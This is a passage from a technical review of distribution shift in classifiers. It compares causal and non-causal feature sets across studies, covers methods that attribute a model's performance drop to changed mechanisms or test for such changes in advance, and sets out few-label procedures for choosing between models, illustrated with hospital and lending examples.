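- Arguably causal features include all of these, together with features that the label may affect in return and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

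For example, one task is to predict whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year, and another is to predict whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes. The accuracy ranges are approximate and come from the paper's plots. They run from the weakest predictor to the strongest, counting always guessing the more common class as a predictor.

| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,664,500 | 1,444,176 |
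| Old environment | Eight US regions | White respondents |
| New environment | New England | Respondents of other races |
| All features | 23 | 25 |
| Arguably causal | 15 | 17 |
| Causal | 4 | 4 |
| Anticausal | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy in the old environment | 68–84% | 87.2–87.8% |
| Accuracy in the new environment | 60–80% | 82.5–83.5% |

For income, the four causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are only arguably causal, because income can affect them too. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are arguably causal, while high blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

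For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. On the eight tasks with enough data from at least two training environments, they trained 23 kinds, including IRM. For each kind, they tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the old environment. They used no data from the new environment to train models or choose settings. They then compared the feature sets by the best combinations of accuracy in the old and new environments that any kind of model achieved. This comparison required about 42,000 models, and checks on the results required another 468,000.

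On all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environments, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. On 7 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common class.

Using only causal features generally didn't reduce the accuracy lost in moving to a new environment. The shift gap was significantly smaller in size with all features than with causal ones on 7 of the 16 tasks. Causal features had the smaller gap on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model using them predicted that every patient would survive.

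The diabetes task shows that a shift gap can have little to do with unstable features. Even a classifier that always predicts "no diabetes" loses between four and five points of accuracy, because the disease is more common in the new environment. But Nastl and Hardt's conclusions held when they used balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight.

Five tasks had anticausal features. Used alone, these features did no better than guessing the most common class in the old environment, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks.

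The specialised methods did not help either. On the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use them, IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found a cause on only one of the six tasks where they applied it. The PC algorithm, an older method that infers causal diagrams from patterns of independence, found causes on 4 of 14 tasks. It listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely a result.

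Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set and, on 14 tasks, tried 500 random feature sets. The only clear exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Models for this task did better at new schools without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That feature almost certainly affects the answer, but its distribution differed greatly between schools.

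They suggest that using all features may work well because the environments are reweighted versions of one another. If so, the best classifier in one environment is also the best in the others, and it makes sense to approximate it with every available feature. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, as under covariate shift. If the weights also depend on the label, the best alarm threshold can move, as it does at the referral centre.

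The results are strong evidence against dropping every feature that is not clearly a cause, but weaker evidence about the full set of true causes, because nobody knows that set. For deaths in hospital, the causal set had 5 of 7,491 features and left out even the vital signs that doctors use to choose treatment.

### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (August 2025), using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift. They looked at three tasks where causal features had done especially badly. On these tasks, many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, had the largest concept shifts. Many of the other features had little or no shift, so models using all the features had stable information that the causal models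 lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either sorted some features wrongly or that unrecorded variables affected both the features and the label. A third explanation is possible, because the plots they rely on appear to measure each feature separately. Causal theory predicts that the label's distribution given all its causes stays the same, but its distribution given only one cause can still change. For instance, smokers in the retirement town may have a higher risk of an illness than smokers elsewhere because more of them are old.

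Another of the three tasks, predicting who has public health insurance, has a simpler problem. The old environment contains only people without a disability, and the new one contains only people with a disability. The features that Machlanski and colleagues highlight include difficulty seeing and cognitive difficulty. Presumably nobody in the training data reported either, so no model could have learned how they relate to insurance.

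They also ran a simulation in which causal features do win. The label is

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r contains the non-causal ones. In training, s is 1. If it stays at 1 in the new environment, the model with all features is better, and if it changes to −1, the causal model is.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if r is a single feature, b is 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. While s is 1, the model with all features adds r to its prediction and has a squared error of 1. The causal model leaves out r, which then acts as extra noise and raises its error to 2. When s changes to −1, the full model still adds r instead of subtracting it, so its error rises to 1 + 2² = 5, while the causal model's error stays at 2.

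But r appears in the equation that produces y, so it would also count as a cause of y in a structural causal model. The simulation shows the danger of relying on any feature, cause or effect, whose relation to the label reverses. This is a good reason to prefer stable features, whether or not they are causal.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt write that their results do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tabular datasets like theirs. The theory is about protecting against arbitrarily large changes to the features, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations causal features did best only after a strong shift. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions failed on these datasets, but add that causal knowledge has uses beyond choosing features, such as anticipating which shifts will occur.

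### When an unrecorded cause changes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) attributes Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounding. A hidden variable affects both the features and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. The class proportions, the inputs and the relation between inputs and label can then all change at once, and there may be no set of recorded features whose relation to the label stays the same.

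Suppose each extra day of physiotherapy raises a patient's recovery score by one point, but hospitals with sicker patients give more of it. Patients at one hospital average two days of physiotherapy and a score of 8, while those at another average five days and a score of 5. A regression on the pooled data may give physiotherapy a negative coefficient, as if it slowed recovery. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and two related methods also got the sign of the effect wrong.

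They propose giving the model information about the environment, such as the average of each input there. In this example, the formula

score = days − 2 × (hospital's average days) + 10

fits both hospitals and has the right effect for each extra day. A new hospital could use it without any labels, since it knows its own average. But the formula assumes that hospitals with sicker patients always give more physiotherapy, and two hospitals are far too few to establish that. A recorded proxy for severity, such as the number of drugs a patient takes, would be safer. This could explain why non-causal features helped Nastl and Hardt's models, since some of them may have carried information about hidden causes.

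The slides for the paper *When Shifts Happen* compare Nastl and Hardt's three types of feature set across five methods. The table gives average accuracy in per cent as old environment/new environment. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
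| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

Every method did better in the new environment with all features than with only causal ones. Boosted trees also lost less accuracy with all features (8.2 points) than with only causal ones (11.3 points). But three of the five methods did slightly better in the new environment with the arguably causal features than with all of them. The slides don't identify the datasets behind these averages. They also don't show how thoroughly the methods were tuned, which could matter a great deal for IRM and VREx.

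The slides also report a "sign consistency" score, which seems to measure how often each quantity in the theory changed in the expected direction. For boosted trees, the score was 0.89 for both concept shift and the information that the features carry about the label within each environment. It was only 0.36 for differences in the features between environments, so the support for the theory is uneven.

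*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, examines why boosted trees perform better than specialised methods on tabular data with hidden confounding.

### What a fair benchmark would contain

Results have been disappointing on image benchmarks as well as on tabular data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that no method designed for new environments consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled image data when they tuned all the methods fairly. One response is that the benchmarks lack the shifts that these methods address. Machlanski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Salaudeen and colleagues on spurious correlations that reverse in the new environment. If a correlation weakens but keeps its direction, a model can still benefit from using it.

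Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who favour causal methods, and ask them for real datasets where the methods succeed. If researchers select a dataset because a correlation reverses in it, a causal method will probably win, but the result won't show how often deployers will meet such reversals. It would be better for researchers to fix the environments in advance, for instance by training on the hospitals that had joined a network by 2020 and testing on every hospital that joined later.

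The number of training environments may matter as much as the type of shift. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out that guarantees for invariant prediction assume the training environments are varied enough to cover every combination of causal and unstable factors. In the metal-token example, the environments would have to include clear and cloudy lungs, each with and without a token. If no training hospital put a token on a healthy patient's scan, the data may not show which feature to trust. With few environments, nobody can check whether every combination is covered.

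Vuong and colleagues also argue that a good predictor must do well in all the training environments and keep all the information about the causal factors. They add that methods that enforce invariance can lose some of this information. Averaging several models, or versions of one model from different stages of its training, helps preserve it and has beaten ordinary training by a large margin on image benchmarks.

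Hospital records offer some evidence that stable features can help when the shift is large. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements got much worse. Models held up surprisingly well when experts had first grouped different records of the same bodily quantity, such as several codes for heart rate. This result supports making measurements consistent more than it supports selecting causal features, because the new software changed how the patients' data were recorded and not the patients themselves.

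Anchor regression has performed better on intensive-care data than IRM did on the tabular datasets. In 2025, Londschien, Burger and colleagues applied it and a boosted-tree version to about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. The approach consistently improved predictions for databases left out of training, especially those that differed most from the rest, as its theory predicts. When the expected shift is small, the manufacturer can adjust γ to keep most of the predictive value of unstable features.

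## Finding which change caused an error, and testing for changes in advance

When a classifier makes more errors at a new hospital, several things have often changed at once, and the largest change may not have caused the most errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) points out that two shifts of the same size can move accuracy in opposite directions, depending on whether they bring in more or fewer of the inputs the classifier gets wrong. To decide what to repair, hospital B needs to know how much of the extra error each change caused.

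### Swapping one mechanism at a time

Suppose the software flags every patient with a low oxygen reading. At hospital A, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and low readings occur in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Missed cases make up 2% of all patients and false alarms 9%, so the error rate is 11%. At hospital B, 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a new sensor gives low readings for 40% of healthy patients. Missed cases now make up 6% of all patients and false alarms 28%, so the error rate is 34%.

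*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides such a rise among the causal mechanisms. It uses the causal graph to write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per mechanism, here P(pneumonia) × P(reading | pneumonia). Each factor can come from either hospital, which gives four combinations.

| Prevalence | Sensor | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital A | 11% |
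| Hospital B | Hospital A | 13% |
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 38% |
| Hospital B | Hospital B | 34% |

The effect of each change depends on which comes first. If the prevalence changes first, it adds 2 points and the sensor then adds 21. If the sensor changes first, it adds 27 points, and the higher prevalence then removes 4, because it leaves fewer healthy patients to receive false alarms. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's effect over all possible orders. The sensor's share is (21 + 27)/2 = 24 points and the prevalence's is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. The shares always add up to the total change, here 23 points, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero.

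No hospital has the patients described in the two middle rows, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the error rates for those rows by reweighting hospital A's labelled records. To imitate the new sensor, they would give healthy patients with low readings a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and those with normal readings 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. False alarms then rise from 9% to 36%. As in ordinary importance weighting, trained classifiers can estimate the weights for complex inputs, and hospital A's records must include every kind of case that occurs at hospital B. The method needs labelled cases from both hospitals. Each added mechanism doubles the number of combinations, so long lists require approximations.

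A hospital choosing between repairs should compare how much each would lower the error rate, which can differ from the Shapley share. Going back to the old sensor would cut hospital B's error rate from 34% to 13%, a drop of 21 points, whereas the sensor change's Shapley share is 24 points.

The method also takes the causal graph as given. Suppose only the sensor had changed, raising the error rate from 11% to 38%, and an analyst drew the arrow backwards, from the reading to pneumonia. The factors would be P(reading) and P(pneumonia | reading), and the new sensor would change both. The method would assign 17 percentage points of the increase to the first and 10 to the second, and the analyst might look for two causes.

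Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from four Midwestern hospitals, after removing some of the older patients, and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this rise to the difference in ages. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data removed 36.6% of the rise. This worked better than retraining with the few Southern patients, alone or combined with the original data. The attribution led to a good repair, but this was an easy case, since the researchers had created the shortage of older patients themselves.

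Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When they trained a network on one expert's outlines and tested it on another's, overlap with the expert's outline fell by an average of 7.4% because of differences in outlining and 1.6% because of differences in the images. When they tested on scans from a new centre, the images accounted for 6.5% and the outlining for 2.6%. The first result suggests that agreeing on rules for outlining would help, and the second that making the scanners more alike would. But the study had only 53 patients, and the spread around each average was larger than the average.

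### Splitting the error without a causal graph

A hospital that records a hundred variables is unlikely to have a causal graph it can trust. It can still separate the effect of a change in the inputs from the effect of a change in how they relate to the label. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) does this by reweighting old borrowers to resemble new ones. In one simulation, the share of high-risk borrowers rose from 35% to 75%, and a measure of how well a credit score separates defaulters from other borrowers fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The measure was 20.7% on the reweighted old borrowers, so the new mix of borrowers explained the fall. In a second simulation, the measure fell from 74.6% to 27.3% but was 75.4% on the reweighted old borrowers, so something other than the mix of borrowers caused the fall.

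The framework also trains a classifier to tell old borrowers from new ones. In the second simulation, the two groups had identical distributions, but the classifier scored 0.644 rather than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reweighted measure is therefore safer to rely on.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, add a second level of detail by scoring individual features. They choose some baseline variables, such as age and sex, and split the extra error into the parts due to changes in the baseline variables, in the other features given the baseline, and in the label given all the features. They then score each of the other features by how well a change in that feature alone would reproduce the pattern of extra error across patients.

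Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger patients, and the change in all the features raises the error rate by 10 points among older patients and 2 points among younger ones. If a change in the oxygen reading alone would raise it by 9 points among older patients and 2 among younger ones, the reading scores 1 − (1² + 0²)/(10² + 2²) = 0.99. If a change in cough alone would raise it by 6 points in both groups, cough matches the average rise of 6 points but scores only 1 − (4² + 4²)/(10² + 2²) = 0.69. The method scores sets of features in the same way, uses Shapley values to give each feature its share, and calculates confidence intervals.

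In one test, a model trained on general patients at a San Francisco hospital predicted whether heart-failure patients would return within 30 days. It was 53% accurate, compared with 70% on general patients. Nearly every feature had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to explain the drop. The decomposition attributed it mainly to differences in the inputs, especially two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance-use disorders in remission. Doctors there found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients report current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis mattered more.

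Without a graph, this kind of split can make one cause appear as two. If only the sensor changes in the pneumonia example, the split assigns about 14 points to the change in readings and 13 to the change in what a reading means. Both figures correctly describe the data, but neither identifies the sensor as the cause. The method also cannot score the baseline variables individually, and like the method of Zhang and colleagues, it needs labels from the new site.

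### Finding the patients for whom the classifier got worse

A classifier's average error can rise only slightly even when its error rises sharply for some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SHIFT, a procedure with two stages of statistical tests. The user first sets a minimum subgroup size, such as 5% of patients, and a tolerable rise in the subgroup's error, such as 5 points.

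The first stage tests separately whether a change in the inputs, or a change in their relation to the label, has pushed any subgroup of that size past the tolerance. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the most suspicious subgroup and another to test it, because a subgroup chosen for its high error could look bad in the same data just by chance. A positive result is good evidence of a problem, but SHIFT can miss harmful changes, so a negative result is weaker evidence of safety. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each environment, it detected a harmful change in the inputs in 94% of runs but a harmful change in their relation to the label in only 56%.

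The second stage looks for variables that could explain the loss, and it reverses the burden of proof. For each variable or set of variables, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that a change in it explains the loss, and lists it unless the test rejects that hypothesis. With few cases, the test can reject few hypotheses, so a long list may mean only that the hospital needs more labels.

SHIFT was most useful for a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits was the top explanation for both kinds of change, the same pattern that the new sensor produces. Singh and colleagues traced it to a similar fault, a difference in how the two hospitals extracted the number of visits from their records. After they corrected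 this, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

SHIFT and the hierarchical decomposition can disagree about which variables explain a drop in performance. In both studies, a neural network trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska did worse in Louisiana. The decomposition attributed most of the loss to a change in the relation between features and insurance, with income the main contributor. SHIFT identified demographic variables for both kinds of change. The studies used different samples and networks, but the choice of baseline variables may also matter. The decomposition used age, sex and race as its baseline, so it could not have singled them out.

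### Testing which mechanisms have changed

A hospital with a causal graph but no list of suspects can test each mechanism directly. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed such tests because models that were about equally accurate for different groups of patients at one site often weren't at another. Their tests estimate the shift set, one variable at a time:

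1. Weight the patients from both sites so that the variable's causal parents have the same distribution.
2. Compare the variable's weighted average at the two sites.
3. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, draw an arrow from the square to that variable.

In the retirement town, for instance, 16% of patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% at hospital A. Weighting the records so that half the patients at each site are over 65 makes the rate 13.75% at both. By this test, the diagram therefore has no arrow from the square to pneumonia.

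Schrouff and colleagues first examined a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on cases from two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia. Tests for distribution shift detected differences in everything they covered. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed between the countries even among patients with the same condition. In one group of older women, a typical case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia.

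The second model used health records to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it in general units and tested it in cardiac units. They found changes between the two in age and sex, in five existing illnesses and in treatments. After accounting for the other variables, they found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the length of stay. They think that one unrecorded variable, the reason for admission, caused most of these changes.

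They then tested a correction that did not use such a diagnosis. They adjusted the predictions in the general units to equalise error rates between age groups, which reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. The same adjustment increased the gap in the cardiac units to 11.4 points.

The tests compare only averages, so they can miss a change that doesn't alter the average, and they miss more changes when samples are small. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using them to find suspicious mechanisms rather than to certify that mechanisms are stable. The tests also don't measure how much error each change caused, so it makes sense to run them first and then divide the error among the mechanisms that fail.

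### Distinguishing a changed population from a broken record

All of these methods need recent labels, at least to answer questions about the label itself. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave and finds out weeks later who did. One day, recorded listening falls. Either people are listening less, so more of them will leave, or a faulty join between two tables has replaced some users' activity with zeros.

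Estimates of a model's current performance are less accurate when they assume the wrong cause of a shift. Leest and colleagues estimated a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Importance weighting, which assumes that the population changed, was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed but by 0.16 when the tables were faulty. Assuming no change would have been off by only 0.09 when the tables were faulty. A method that assumes only the records changed was off by 0.05 when the tables were faulty and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed.

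Their solution uses the software's logs, which show how often the tables failed to match. They introduce the same fault into old labelled records and reweight these using variables that the fault did not affect. The model's score on these records estimates its current performance, and a second run without the fault estimates how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, this generally improved both estimates. The method works only for faults that leave a trace in the logs. Hospital B could create such a trace by storing the sensor's model number with every reading.

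### Searching for a harmful change before it happens

A manufacturer would rather find a weakness before selling the software. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use only source data to search for the most harmful plausible change to a mechanism.

In their example, half the patients have a disease, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. The classifier uses whether a doctor ordered the test and, if so, the result, which tends to be higher in ill patients. It gives an untested patient a 27% probability of disease, which is correct as long as doctors keep ordering tests at the same rates.

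A single number, δ, represents a change in those habits:

log-odds of a test = −1 + 2 × (disease) + δ

where disease is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. At δ = −2, doctors test 27% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, and at δ = 2 they test 95% and 73%. The classifier's log-loss is 0.54 at δ = 0, about 0.69 at δ = −2 and about 0.60 at δ = 2. A cut in testing is therefore the greater danger, because it leaves most ill patients untested and the classifier treats them as probably healthy.

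The robustness set is the range of changes the search covers, and someone with clinical knowledge has to choose it. If the set allows testing rates for ill and healthy patients to change separately and without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones, which is so unlikely that it is hardly worth preparing for.

With one parameter, the manufacturer can simply try many values. With dozens, the search is difficult and reweighted estimates become unreliable, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss with a quadratic:

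loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + G × δ + ½ × H × δ²

They calculate G and H from how the loss varies with test orders among source patients who have the same diagnosis. Here G is about −0.026 and H about 0.082. The approximation is almost exact at δ = −1. At δ = −2 it gives 0.75 instead of 0.69, but it still identifies the correct end of the range.

Another test used a network that predicts gender from artificial photographs of faces. In the photographs, 31 parameters control how attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick occur together. The quadratic search took a hundredth of a second and found changes that lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A search based on reweighting took two seconds and found changes that lowered it only to 88.9%.

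The result covers only the mechanisms that someone thought to include. The method can change how often attributes occur in photographs, but not how a camera or scanner renders them. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) test for changes of scanner with a causal generative model, which redraws a chest X-ray or mammogram as if it came from another type of scanner while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. A classifier's performance on the redrawn images predicted its performance on real images from elsewhere substantially better than its performance on images with simple changes in brightness or contrast did. This presumably works only for scanners whose images the generative model was trained on.

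### When people respond to the classifier

A classifier can also cause the shift. Once loan applicants learn what a bank's classifier rewards, some will change their applications to suit it. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study when a classifier that uses only causes of the label can withstand such changes.

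Suppose people with family support repay a loan if they earn at least $30,000, and people without it repay if they earn at least $40,000. The bank can't see who has support. Education is a clue, because people with support tend to be more educated, but in this example it doesn't affect repayment. If the bank favors applicants with diplomas, someone who earns $32,000 and has no support may get a diploma, receive the loan and default.

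If the bank instead ignores education and requires an income of $40,000, applicants have to raise their incomes to qualify, and everyone who reaches the limit will repay. Suppose applicants will raise their incomes by up to $10,000 to get a loan. Everyone who earns at least $30,000 can then qualify, and anyone still below the limit would have defaulted, so the bank makes no errors. This remains true if applicants are willing to raise their incomes by more than the bank expected.

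Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but under strict conditions. The causal features and the hidden variable must fully determine the label. The hidden variable must matter only within a limited range, and everyone in that range must be able and willing to leave it. If applicants could add only $4,000, the bank would wrongly refuse someone with family support who earns $33,000.

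If chance also affects repayment, no classifier can be perfect. In that case, the log-loss of a classifier trained on past data using only causes stays bounded however much applicants adapt, while the log-loss of one that uses every feature can grow without limit. But in simulations where applicants could make only small changes, the best classifier still gave some weight to the non-causal feature. It ignored that feature when applicants could make large changes.

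This is a better case for causal features than the 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt, where survey respondents and patients had no reason to change their answers to influence a classifier. But the evidence so far comes from simulations, some with real data for the features. Applicants lose in the short run, because the stricter rule approves fewer of them or requires more effort. They can gain in the long run if defaulting would harm them enough.

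### Matching the correction to the cause

If several mechanisms have changed, the order of the corrections matters. At hospital B, which has a new sensor and a higher prevalence, the software flags 52% of patients. Applying the confusion-matrix formula to that rate would give a prevalence of 60%, twice the true figure, so the hospital should recalibrate the sensor before estimating prevalence.

Anyone investigating an error should also check how doctors assigned the labels before deciding that the disease has changed. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The labels for a pneumonia classifier would therefore have changed partly because of how hospitals recorded cases.

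| Diagnosed cause | Evidence for it | Fitting correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases have become more costly than before | The hospital's priorities have changed, but the data have not | Move the threshold |
| The disease is more common | Ill and healthy patients each have the same inputs as before | Label-shift correction |
| A sensor or a data pipeline records the same patients differently | Paired measurements disagree, or logs show a fault | Recalibrate the measurement or repair the pipeline |
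| A treatment or testing policy has changed, or people manipulate an input | The input's relation to the label has changed, and nobody can restore the old meaning | Drop the feature and refit, if the change is large enough to justify losing its information |
| The mix of patients has changed | Reweighted old records reproduce the new error rate | None if the classifier is accurate for every group, otherwise retrain with more cases from the weak groups |
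| The definition of the disease has changed | Doctors now label the same patients differently | Retrain, or refit the last layer, with new labels |
| Most mechanisms have changed at once | Tests find changes in the patients, the labels and the inputs | Retrain with labelled cases from the new site |

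## Using causal knowledge to adapt faster

Hospital B may narrow the cause of its errors to two possibilities but be unable to tell which is right. A model using age and the oxygen reading is best if the new sensor behaves like the old one, but a model using age alone is safer if it doesn't. Twenty confirmed diagnoses are far too few to train a new network, but they may be enough to choose between two existing models.

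### Letting a few labels choose between models

Kostin and colleagues give a procedure for this choice in linear regression, where the label is a number. It starts from a list of candidate feature sets, which always includes the set of all features. A hospital that knows its causal diagram and shift set can keep the list very short, while one that knows less has to include every set that might be invariant.

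1. Fit one model per feature set on the source data, and split the labelled target cases into two halves.
2. Fit another model to the first half of the target cases alone. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ too much from this model's. If none remain, use the target-only model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, with more weight on those that have lower errors.
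4. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ too much from the average, then recompute the average. Repeat until no more candidates drop out.

Step 2 guards against negative transfer. The target-only model has an error of its own, roughly proportional to the number of features d divided by the number of labelled target cases n. A source model that differs from it by much more than this is probably worse. The limit on the mean squared difference between their predictions is

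C × (d + log(1/α)) / n

where α is the accepted probability of failure and C depends on how noisy the labels are. If C is 1 and α is 5%, the limit for 10 features and 50 labels is 0.26. When the label's own mechanism has changed a lot, every candidate may exceed the limit, and the hospital gets the model it would have trained without any source data.

Averaging in step 3 helps when two models have almost the same error but in opposite directions. If one predicts 1.0 too high and the other 1.1 too low, finding out which is worse takes a great many labels, but their average is only 0.05 too low.

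The main result is that finding the better of two candidate models takes about 1/margin labels, where the margin is the difference between their squared errors on the target distribution. For example, suppose the first model is right apart from random noise with variance 1, and the second always predicts b too high, so the margin is b². On each labelled case, the second model's squared error is larger by b² on average, with a standard deviation of 2b. Over n cases, the standard error of the average difference is 2b/√n, so the expected difference is twice its standard error when n = 16/b², or 16/margin. This is 4 labels if b is 2, 16 if b is 1 and 64 if b is 0.5. In less convenient cases, picking the model with the lowest error on the labelled cases can take on the order of 1/margin² labels, so the procedure is more elaborate.

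Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. With fewer examples than some constant divided by the margin, any method that picks one of the two models has, on some problems, a fixed chance of picking the worse one. A method that may combine them still has a fixed chance of losing at least an eighth of the margin.

The positive half of the result holds only if the source data is plentiful, the better candidate is close to the best possible linear model, and there are somewhat more target labels than features. It doesn't apply to a hospital with 40 features and five labels, however large the margin. Above that minimum, the number of labels needed doesn't depend on how small an error the hospital wants, whereas a model trained only on target cases needs twice as many labels to halve its excess error.

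Large shifts make it easier to choose between models because they make the bad ones much worse. In the linear example with two causes and two effects of the label, the margin between the model that leaves out the shifted effect and the model with all the features is 0.28 at a shift of t = 2 and 2.61 at t = 5, so the number of labels needed for that margin falls to about a ninth. When the two models are almost equally good, a small sample cannot identify the better one, but it hardly matters which one the hospital uses.

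When Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with only four target labels, the procedure had higher error than the invariant model at medium shifts, and its error grew with the number of candidates. Using eight labels removed much of this excess error. At large shifts, the procedure matched the invariant model's error even when the candidates included all 16 possible feature sets. Knowing the diagram therefore helped most at medium shifts in this example. Once the shift was large enough, the procedure could identify the bad models from a handful of labels without the diagram.

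Another test of the procedure used measurements from a light tunnel, a physical test rig with lamps, polarisers and sensors whose causal structure is known. The task was to predict one sensor's value. The source data came from three environments with 10,000 measurements each, and the candidates were the feature sets that passed the test used in invariant causal prediction. In the target environment, the pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and the output of invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labels, and with more labels it gained an advantage over picking the candidate with the lowest error.

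In a second experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. The source data were cells without any intervention and cells from three environments, each with a different gene suppressed. Many unrecorded genes affect the ten recorded ones, and no feature set passed the invariance test, so the list had to include all 512 subsets of the nine genes. They used 5 to 60 labelled target cells. They count both experiments as support for their theory. For the gene data, however, they chose the environment with the largest shift as the target, where selection should be easiest, and had only 62 cells left for measuring the error.

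In a third experiment, 21 candidate models built on CLIP's frozen features predicted the brightness of the lamps from photographs taken inside the tunnel. Three training methods, including IRM, produced very similar models with high errors in the new environment. Picking the candidate with the lowest error caused negative transfer, even though a target-only model was among the candidates. The new procedure avoided negative transfer.

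The proofs cover only linear regression, and extending them to classifiers would require new ways of calculating the limits in steps 2 and 4. In the experiments, Kostin and colleagues set the constants in those limits by a rule of thumb that worked best in practice but might not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### Reusing a mechanism with different inputs

Leaving out features is no help if every feature's relation to the label has changed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, show that source data can still be useful in this case. In their example, there are three inputs, each a digit from 0 to 9, and the label is also a digit:

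- Source: Y = X₁ − X₂ + noise (mod 10)
- Target: Y = X₃ − X₂ + noise (mod 10)

The noise is 0 in 91% of cases, and "mod 10" means that results wrap around to stay between 0 and 9. If the inputs are 7, 2 and 5, the label is usually 7 − 2 = 5 in the source and 5 − 2 = 3 in the target. In general, no set of inputs has the same relation to the label in both environments, so a search for an invariant feature set fails. But the mechanism is still a subtraction, and only its inputs have changed. A model that has learned from source data how the label depends on (X₁, X₂) will predict correctly in the target if it is given (X₃, X₂) instead.

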